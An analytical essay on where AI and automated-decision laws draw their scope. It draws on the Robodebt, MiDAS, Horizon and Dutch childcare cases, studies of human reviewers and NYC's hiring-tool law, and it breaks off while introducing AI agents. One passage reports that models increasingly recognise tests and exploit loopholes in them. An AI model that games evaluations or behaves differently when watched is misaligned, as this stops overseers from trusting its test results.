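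The reply supports having authority-based laws, but not having only those. A model could also fall outside both sets of rules. For example, a distilled model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations might find software flaws for anyone who asks, without making a decision about anybody. It would be below California's compute threshold and outside an authority-based law, though in the EU the Commission could at least designate it.

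### Proposals to regulate training itself

In 2026, American legislators and companies began proposing federal rules for frontier models, including some that would limit how developers train them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, used California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but let officials change it by rule. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill placed heavier duties on larger developers and would have required the very largest to hire licensed outside verifiers.

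In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in early August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed controlling when companies may develop AI above a specified level of capability. One objection is that China would catch up. They reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because its companies would have less capable models to distil or steal. This only partly answers the objection, because Chinese companies also make their own advances.

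Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, drew criticism from opposite directions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast gives that complaint some support. Safety advocates objected to the government's limited power to stop a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

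The two complaints are compatible, because a bill can cover too many models and still do too little about the dangerous ones. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later appealed again for federal regulation of all frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the appeal met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

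*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills that existed by early December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

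The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating training. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the inputs to their development. Hashim and colleagues say its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once. If a company's training compute grew fourfold each year, it would grow eightfold in those 18 months.

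The draft would also let the Center require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over the development of new models, which Hashim and colleagues think amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Schuett had suggested that a law on very advanced AI could name the capability of concern, recursive self-improvement. He defined it as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly, which, read literally, might include a spam filter that retrains itself every night. The SAFE AI Act's drafters instead chose a test of delegated authority, based on how much of the research people still control. An inspector would then have to establish whether the researchers who approve an AI system's experiments really evaluate them, much as a court has to decide whether a benefits officer actually considered a claim.

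## Does the technique predict the harm?

The most direct test of whether a system's technique predicts its danger comes from Australia. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) rated each system on a list of automated systems in the New South Wales government for risk and for whether it met the EU's definition of AI. The AI systems turned out to be no riskier than the rest, which is evidence against using technique as a proxy for risk.

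### A count of 163 systems

The list began with a university survey that the state's ombudsman commissioned in 2023. The survey team asked every state department, state agency and local council to name the systems that helped them make decisions affecting the public, including systems built with ordinary programming. The ombudsman's office checked and extended the answers in early 2024, bringing the list to 266 systems. Bello y Villarino and colleagues dropped the councils' systems and any that were only planned or already retired, which left 163 systems in use or under development in state government.

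For the measure of risk, they used the state's AI Assessment Framework, which agencies have had to follow since March 2022. Under the version of July 2024, a system poses "potential elevated risk" if it meets any one of six indicators:

- It produces or directly influences an administrative decision with legal or similarly significant effects.
- It triggers a real-world action with more than a negligible effect.
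- It operates autonomously, or could produce harmful outputs without a person starting it.
- Its developers trained it on sensitive information, or its outputs can contain such information.
- Its failure or misuse could harm somebody.
- It gives no explanation of its results that laypeople can follow and experts can assess.

The framework applies only to AI, but the researchers applied its indicators to every system on the list. One of them rated all 163 systems from short written descriptions, in three passes spread over several weeks so that one set of ratings would not influence the next. One pass covered the six indicators, another whether the EU AI Act would treat the system's use as high-risk, and another whether the system was AI under the Act. For that last question, the rater followed the European Commission's guidelines, so hand-written rules did not count as AI.

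The rater could give a clear answer on both the six indicators and the definition of AI for 113 systems:

| | Not AI | AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No elevated risk** | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| **Potentially elevated risk** | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| **All** | 63 | 50 | 113 |
| **Share with elevated risk** | 46% | 40% | 43% |

Of the 49 systems with potentially elevated risk, 29 were not AI, so the framework did not require anyone to assess them. One is a decision tree that helps prison staff classify inmates, and another registers a birth automatically if the parents' form passes every rule. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that agencies may have built these systems with great care even though the framework did not oblige them to.

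In the bottom row, 20 of the 50 AI systems had elevated risk (40 per cent), against 29 of the 63 others (46 per cent). With groups this small, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the table does not show that AI systems are safer. But being AI did not mark out the riskier systems either. An official who picked the 50 AI systems would have found 20 of the risky ones, while one who picked 50 of the 113 systems at random would have found about 22 on average (50 × 49 ÷ 113 ≈ 21.7).

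On the same figures, a rule limited to AI burdens 30 systems without elevated risk and misses 29 with it. Extending the rule to all 113 systems would catch those 29 but burden another 34 without elevated risk. The extension is worth making if missing a risky system is more than about 1.2 times as bad as burdening one without elevated risk (34 ÷ 29), and few legislators would put the ratio lower than that.

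A system's use predicted its risk much better than its technique did. The rater gave clear answers on both measures of risk for 104 systems. Of the 35 in uses that the EU would treat as high-risk, 25 (71 per cent) had elevated risk under the New South Wales indicators, compared with 18 of the other 69 (26 per cent). Some of this difference arises because both measures look at effects on people and the same person applied both, but it is still far larger than any difference between techniques.

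### Limits of the count

A second rater checked the elevated-risk ratings for 34 randomly chosen systems and agreed with the first on 18. This agreement is weak, but in 12 of the 16 disagreements one rater had found too little detail in the description to decide. They gave opposite answers on only four systems: a toll refund scheme and three chatbots. If the chatbots were all among the 50 AI systems, and the second rater was right that they posed elevated risk, the share of AI systems posing elevated risk would rise to 23 of 50, or 46 per cent, the same as for the other systems.

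Nobody double-checked which systems were AI. The 50 systems without clear ratings could also change the result. If all 50 were AI with elevated risk, the share for AI would be 70 of 100. Other researchers can redo the ratings, because Bello Villarino and Sinclair (2025) published them as a dataset, *Analysis of Risk levels and use of AI in Automated Decision-Making systems*.

The indicators also measure potential harm, and nobody counted how many people these systems had hurt. The list contains no police systems, because the ombudsman has no authority over the police, and it describes early 2024, before AI agents were common in government. The survey covered only systems that help make decisions affecting the public, so its results don't apply to a general-purpose model that helps a stranger find software flaws.

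The study's data cannot independently test the proxy used in authority-based definitions, because two of the six indicators concern authority, namely whether a system influences a decision and whether it operates autonomously. A system with that kind of authority has elevated risk by definition. Two other indicators lean towards technique, as they cover training on sensitive information and results that nobody can explain. Those two should have raised the share for AI, so the 40 per cent figure weakens the case for technique even more.

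The study also raises a problem for the narrower kind of authority-based definition, which covers only solely automated decisions. A person made the final decision in the overwhelming majority of the systems surveyed, so such a rule would miss many of the 49 unless a court found, as in *SCHUFA*, that officials drew strongly on the output.

New South Wales has since replaced the framework the researchers tested, as Pollock (2026) reported in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*. An agency now answers 16 questions, including some about the system's autonomy and the type of decision it influences, and built-in scoring sets the risk level. In Digital NSW's *AI for public servants understanding new AI assessment framework*, an official says this first stage takes 15 minutes. The old assessment could take more than 40 hours.

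The new questions give authority more weight, but they still apply only to agencies deploying "systems with AI components", according to Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. That limit is harder to defend now that an assessment takes 15 minutes instead of 40 hours. Assessing the 63 systems that were not AI would have taken 2,520 hours at the old rate and would now take less than 16. The state's auditors have already asked more of Revenue NSW, which collects fines, by telling it to keep a current risk assessment for every automation and AI tool it uses, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*.

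### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Ratings of potential harm are only indirect evidence, but several simple systems have caused documented harm. The best known in Australia is Robodebt, which the government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The Royal Commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes how it worked. Software compared the income people declared each fortnight with the yearly totals their employers reported to the tax office. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If she did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the reported period of employment and recalculated her benefit.

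Suppose a student works from July to December, earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. From January to June she studies, earns nothing and receives a benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. She has been paid correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer, however, reports A$13,000 for the whole tax year. The software averages this to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. It then calculates that she should have lost (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 of benefit in each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying, and raises a debt of A$2,275. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings the total to A$2,502.50.

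Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. A Federal Court judge thought it "should have been obvious" to the ministers and senior officials in charge that many recipients did not earn a steady income, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*. The Commission read the results of the department's own pilot as implying that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

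The arithmetic was plainly wrong, but the department had averaged incomes before Robodebt without a disaster. It had done so only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched what she had earned. Compliance officers read the file and could demand records from employers. They had reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each year. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments across its first three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, roughly 14 times as many. It reached that number by removing the officers from the process and making recipients disprove the debt.

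The method of calculation was therefore old, but the department now gave it more authority. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. The Commission also called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

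Putting people back into the decisions would not have been enough. In early 2017 a whistle-blower at the benefits agency described a rule that stopped officers from checking the software's results against evidence that recipients had already supplied. An officer under that rule would have been present at the decision without any real authority over it. The department later added a manual check, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. Using averaging to prove a debt was also unlawful, whether a person or software did the calculation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the court's judgment on a new settlement, Beach (2026) listed "ministerial incompetence" among the subjects of the case. No definition of AI or of automated decisions would have fixed that, although a duty to test and publish the method might have exposed the error sooner. The Royal Commission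 into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and did not limit the recommendation to any technique.

A later Australian case isolates the role of authority better, because it did not depend on faulty data. Until 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then made this discretionary and required an official to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody changed the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. It cut off income support for 964 people before the department paused the cancellations in July 2024, and another 45 lost theirs after the pause. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) found the cancellations unlawful. The software could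 have harmed these people even if all its data about them had been correct, because the law no longer authorized automatic cancellations.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistakes with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, as Robodebt did with yearly earnings. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not answer within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

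MiDAS reached its fraud findings by following fixed rules set out in logic trees, so a definition of AI that excludes rule-based systems would have missed it. A test of solely automated decisions would have covered many of its decisions, but not all. The agency later reviewed the fraud cases decided between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the software had decided with no human involvement, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

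The agency may have sent staff a different kind of case, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right. The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, as supporters of authority-based definitions would expect. Yet staff working from the same data and the same suspicions still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people, assuming each case involved a different person. A law that exempted every case with human involvement would not have covered them.

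### Horizon and the word of a computer

Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, is a harder case for both sides. The software recorded sales and cash in each branch and calculated what the branch should hold. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall. Bugs made Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist. At one branch in Scotland, an £8,000 cash transfer did not clear from the screen, so the sub-postmaster pressed "enter" again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and showed £24,000 as missing.

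Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that drew on Horizon's figures. Many went to prison or lost their homes. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system had caused shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

The damage began with poor data, and Horizon used no machine learning. It also made no decisions about sub-postmasters. Managers decided to demand the money, prosecutors decided to bring charges, and juries convicted. English law made it easier for them to trust the figures, because courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters could hardly find such evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known faults.

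Horizon would sit at the top left of the housing benefit grid, among fixed-rule systems that only inform a human. A test of solely automated decisions would not have covered it. A test of influence, such as Colorado's, would fit better, because its figures plainly influenced what happened to people. But the Post Office bought Horizon to keep accounts, and an official applying such a test in 1999 would have had little reason to see it as a system for deciding who was a thief. Its authority grew from how other people treated its output. Only a rule that required officials to reassess systems in use, and what people were using them to prove, would have had much chance of catching it.

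### Where learning mattered

In all of these cases, people wrote the rules, and anyone with one person's records and a calculator could have found the error. Bello y Villarino and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an exception to their pattern because part of the system had learned from data.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past claims to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. A 2021 analysis by Amnesty International found that the model raised an applicant's score for not having Dutch nationality. Officials received the score without the reasons for it, so they could not tell that nationality had contributed to a claim's selection for review. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for discriminatory processing.

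Learning caused real harm in this case. The bias appeared only across thousands of claims, so a parent or an official could not have found it by checking one file. A technique-based definition would have covered the model and imposed duties to examine the training data and test for bias. A definition limited to solely automated decisions would probably not have covered it, because a person reviewed each flagged claim.

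Families lost most of the money, however, for other reasons. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who could not document a small part of her childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also ran their own investigations of childminding agencies, which brought many families under suspicion. The model affected who came under scrutiny, but the harsh repayment rule determined how much they had to repay for a mistake. Somebody also had to choose nationality as an input, and an official could have added it just as easily to a hand-written points system, though it would have been easier to spot there.

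The Robodebt Commission warned that future programmes using AI could have even more disastrous effects because of AI's speed and scale and because it is harder to understand, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports this concern for general-purpose models. Developers still understand little of how these models produce their outputs, and a model that handles a difficult problem may fail at an easier one. Testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. When such a model runs as an agent, people have less chance to step in before a failure causes harm.

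None of these problems arose with Robodebt. Its pilot gave an accurate warning, and officials ignored it. With a general-purpose model, officials could run a careful pilot, get good results and still be wrong about how the model would treat claimants. That is a good reason to add requirements for these models, such as continued monitoring after launch.

It is a much weaker reason to draw a law's outer boundary where the EU does. The small decision tree fitted to past housing benefit awards counts as AI under EU law, yet it is easy to read and cannot detect when it is being tested. The dangers most specific to AI come from a small group of systems well inside the boundary, while MiDAS and Robodebt were outside it.

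## Can a regulator tell who really decides?

An authority-based definition can cover fixed-rule systems like MiDAS and Robodebt, but the regulator must work out how much authority the software really has. Formal authority is easy to establish, because a statute, contract or staff manual names the person who decides. Real authority depends on what that person does with each file, which often leaves little trace. A firm that wants to stay outside a law on solely automated decisions can therefore appoint a reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes.

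Suppose a housing agency's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 of them wrong. The agency then has an official review every decision, and she corrects 50 of the errors and approves the other 450. If the law treats any human approval as a human decision, none of the 10,000 decisions was solely automated, so the agency no longer has to tell tenants about the software or offer them an appeal to a human. If those duties would have led 100 of the 500 tenants to contest their decisions and win, adding the reviewer has left tenants worse off as a group, because she corrected only 50.

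Courts can examine whether an approval was only a token one, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber, but only after someone brings a case. Many legislators have assumed that a reviewer who takes the job seriously would catch most errors.

### What reviewers catch

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, tested that assumption against the research. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence contradicts all three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

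Some reviewers defer too much to the algorithm, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Other reviewers override the algorithm badly. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

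Green's explanation is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. Green reports one counter-example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse.

Later studies find that people follow algorithms at very different rates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 70 per cent of the time. That figure is a poor measure of the tool's influence, because it includes cases in which the judge would have released the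 defendant anyway.

Whether people follow the right advice matters more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct, so the rate when the advice was wrong would be higher. The experiment also counted only cases in which people acted on wrong advice, not those in which they failed to act when a system raised no alarm. Such failures are the more likely mistake when software selects which claims an official looks at.

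Two other findings are more worrying. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites work by Sele and Chugunova showing that human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports an experiment in which people who picked job candidates with advice from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. People without the AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. An employer could truthfully say that a human made every choice in either case.

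Some reviewers do outperform the algorithm, including a subset of the judges in *Man and machine*. A model predicted these judges' decisions better once researchers gave it additional information, which suggests that the judges were using facts the algorithm lacked. The same information made the model worse at predicting the decisions of judges who underperformed. The tool's design may also matter. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of an algorithm for child protection workers, suggests that simplifying what the algorithm shows them may work better than building more complex algorithms to work around human biases.

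None of these rates can be applied directly to a benefits office. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. But the results vary so much that a regulator who knows only that a reviewer exists knows very little about how many errors she will catch.

### A hiring law with few takers

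New York City has tried a scope rule that depends on how much employers rely on software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers certain tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) sets out two tests for whether a tool is covered. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the second test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

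The New York rule is much narrower than it sounds. The Colorado employer who gave interviews 80 per cent of the weight and a score 20 per cent would fall outside it, although the score determined who got the job. An employer that weighs a score at 40 per cent, an interview at 35 and a written test at 25 can leave the law's scope by swapping the first two figures in its hiring policy, and no applicant would know whether managers followed the new policy.

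The rule is stronger on screening, which the department counts as an employment decision. If software alone cuts 500 applicants to 20, the law covers that step even if a manager reads the remaining files carefully.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3 per cent). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

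A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may have no tool that the law covers, or may have decided that its tool is exempt because it does not substantially assist anyone. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, since outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had covered tools, but only 9 per cent if 200 did.

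The researchers wrote to employers to check what they had missed, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The law provides no formal way to challenge such an answer. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which does not by itself exempt a tool from the law.

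In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The auditors also phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

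These numbers reflect a different failure from the one in *Null Compliance*. All 32 companies had published bias audits, so they had mostly accepted that the law applied to them. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors, so a perfect scope rule would not have prevented any of them. The missed violations and lost phone calls are failures of enforcement, and they would have been just as much of a problem under a law with a technique-based definition.

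The 23 employers who said the law did not apply are better evidence of a failure of scope, though some may have been right. Better-trained hotline staff would not help much here, because a rejected applicant cannot see whether her score counted for 40 per cent or 35 and so does not know whether she has grounds to complain. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why it received so few. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to gather such evidence when the scope rule depends on facts that applicants cannot see.

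Employers also had a reason to withhold audits that was largely unrelated to the law's scope or enforcement. A published audit showing bias could help applicants sue for discrimination, while the fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them.

### The spreadsheet problem

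A legislature can make evasion harder by covering every system that assists a decision. The law that created New York City's 2018 task force on automated decision systems covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make decisions or "assist in making" them. The task force could not agree on what to do with that definition.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) explained in its final report that this definition, read literally, covers an employee who types figures into a spreadsheet, adds them up and looks at the total. It might even cover an internet search. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that no important system escaped. Others thought a broad definition would divert the city's attention from the systems the council had been worried about and make any recommendations infeasible. The task force considered alternatives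 for months without reaching a consensus. It finally proposed that the city rank systems by priority, using questions about the size and permanence of their effects, the personal data involved, how easily staff could explain them, and whether they used machine learning.

*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a report by critics of the process, puts more of the blame on city officials. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor announced the task force, its chairs told the city council that they did not plan to list the systems agencies were using. They also admitted that the task force had not yet examined any of them. It eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

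Richardson's account explains the stall better. Without a list, members could not tell whether a broad definition would bring in 50 systems or 50,000, and an argument about over-inclusion is hard to settle without that number. The law also had a narrower definition, limited to decisions on rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". A spreadsheet that weighs the factors in a benefit claim would meet it, and probably should, while one that totals an office's paper orders would not. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, task force member Meredith Whittaker had argued for this approach, in which a spreadsheet's purpose and context of use determine whether it counts.

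A broad scope is still a problem if every covered system is subject to heavy duties. O'Shaughnessy recommends that regulators start with a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible, or to deal with harms that only complex algorithms cause. Richardson's later idea of using a broad definition for inventories fits that advice, but New York City has found even an inventory difficult to compile. In September, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that state auditors had criticised the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of AI tools.

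### Looking for influence

A law can apply whenever software influenced the outcome, not only when it replaced a person. Colorado's law takes this approach, as did the EU's Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*. An official who approves 9,950 of the software's 10,000 proposals cannot exempt them from such a law merely by signing them. But influence is harder to prove than the absence of a human, because it depends on what the official would have done without the software.

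The admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tests only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, so it does not need to establish whether the human or the algorithm was right. A regulator could ask a housing agency to run a similar test on 400 old files, giving a high risk score to half of them at random and a low one to the rest. If officials refused 70 of the 200 claims with high scores and 30 of the 200 with low scores, the high score would have raised the refusal rate from 15 to 35 per cent. Because the scores were assigned at random, the difference would be good evidence that they influenced the decisions.

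The test requires the agency's cooperation, and officials who know about it may read more carefully than usual. The result is also an average, so it cannot show whether the score changed the decision in a particular tenant's case. An average may still be enough for a scope rule, because the regulator needs only to classify the system, not to decide each claim again.

### Defining a real review

Other rules, such as California's, require a reviewer to understand the output, weigh other information and have authority over the decision. Green found much the same conditions in policies on "meaningful" review elsewhere. An inspector can check some of these conditions from job descriptions and training records, which is easier than reconstructing a decision.

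There is little evidence that reviewers who meet these conditions catch more errors. Judges already have the authority to disagree with an algorithm and often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The official who missed 450 errors might have had full authority, training and the tenant's whole file.

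This matters less if the conditions are duties. A law can reasonably require an agency to train its reviewers and give them enough time. Exempting the agency from the law once it has done so is riskier, because tenants then lose their other protections in exchange for a review that may not work. Having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has some experimental support, and it also leaves a record that a regulator can compare with the final decision.

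Green would rely much less on the individual reviewer. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and have the justification pass public review. A regulator would not need to establish who really decides, because the duty would apply with or without a reviewer. But evidence that human oversight works is thin, so agencies might have to give up useful tools. People who receive algorithmic advice can make better predictions than people without it, even if they do worse than the algorithm alone. A benefits office with a mediocre reviewer may therefore make fewer mistakes than one with no software.

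### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. It appeals to regulators because an agency can calculate it from its logs. Some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often.

A very low rate is evidence that officials are not reviewing the outputs. If they change none of 10,000 outputs from a tool known to be wrong 5 per cent of the time, they are almost certainly not reviewing anything. Higher rates are ambiguous. The table below uses the 10,000 claims, of which the software gets 500 wrong. In this example, each claim is either granted or refused, so changing a wrong decision makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong.

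| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions changed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrects one error in ten** | 0.5% | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| **Does the same, but also changes 1% of correct decisions** | 1.45% | 50 | 95 | 545 |
| **Changes one claim in 20 at random** | 5% | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| **Finds every error** | 5% | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last two reviewers have the same override rate, but one leaves no errors and the other leaves nearly twice as many as the software made. The second reviewer looks more independent than the first but does more harm. If a law exempted any system with an override rate above 3 per cent, an agency could qualify by telling staff to reverse a few claims each day.

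Reviewers also override the software for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of caseworkers who assign people to public services, overrides varied over time and shifted towards whichever service had newly vacant places. A regulator comparing two offices might therefore wrongly conclude that the one with more vacancies has more independent staff.

A high override rate can indicate a problem with the tool. Green argues that policymakers who trust an algorithm only if people override it often should improve it or stop using it. A low rate can result from a good reviewer checking a very accurate system. If the software got only 20 of the 10,000 claims wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2 per cent.

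To interpret the rate, a regulator needs to know which outputs were wrong. An agency could mix 100 old claims with known errors into the official's queue, without sending out any letters, and count how many she catches. The official in the first row would find about ten. A second team could also decide a random sample of live claims without seeing the software's proposals, which would reveal the errors she missed and the correct proposals she wrongly changed. Both methods take staff time, so they are more practical for a system that decides thousands of claims than for a small employer that hires four people a year.

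### Disputes about technique

Technique-based tests need judgement too, as the EU's trouble with regression shows, and Local Law 144 has a similar difficulty. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes the covered techniques as those that generate a prediction or classification and also identify the inputs and their relative importance to improve its accuracy. This description probably excludes a points formula that a recruiter wrote from experience, but it covers one with weights fitted to past hires. If a recruiter rounds the fitted weights and adjusts two by hand, a lawyer could argue either way.

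The 23 employers who said the law did not apply to them may have had this test in mind, or the test of whether a tool assists or replaces discretion, or they may have had no tool. *Null Compliance* does not break down their reasons, so its low counts are not clear evidence against authority-based definitions.

Still, a regulator can settle a dispute about technique more cheaply than one about authority. If 300 employers lease the same tool, one inquiry into the vendor's records could establish the technique for all of them. The regulator would have to check separately how much weight each employer gives the score, and that can change when a manager leaves or the number of applications doubles. *Null Compliance* treats it as a defect that two employers with identical models can have different legal duties. Supporters of authority-based definitions can reply that the duties should differ, since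 a score that nobody reads does no harm, but finding out which employers read it costs money.

Much of that cost depends on who has to prove what. Colorado often puts the burden of proof on the employer. New York let employers judge for themselves whether its law applied, and those that thought it didn't apply didn't have to tell anyone why.

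## How each definition handles AI agents

A regulator has to reconstruct a benefits officer's thinking to find out how far the officer relies on a score. Part of an AI agent's authority is easier to establish, because an agent can send money or delete records only if it has permission on another computer system, and that system usually records who may do what. But most laws on automated decisions apply only when software helps make a decision about a person, and an agent can do a lot of damage without doing that.

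### How authority reaches an agent

Suppose a letting agency, a firm that finds tenants for landlords, sets up an AI agent to handle enquiries about its flats. The agency gives it authority by several routes:

| Route | Example | What keeps the agent within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | "Find a tenant for Flat 12, and do not offer it below £1,000 a month" | The model's tendency to follow instructions |
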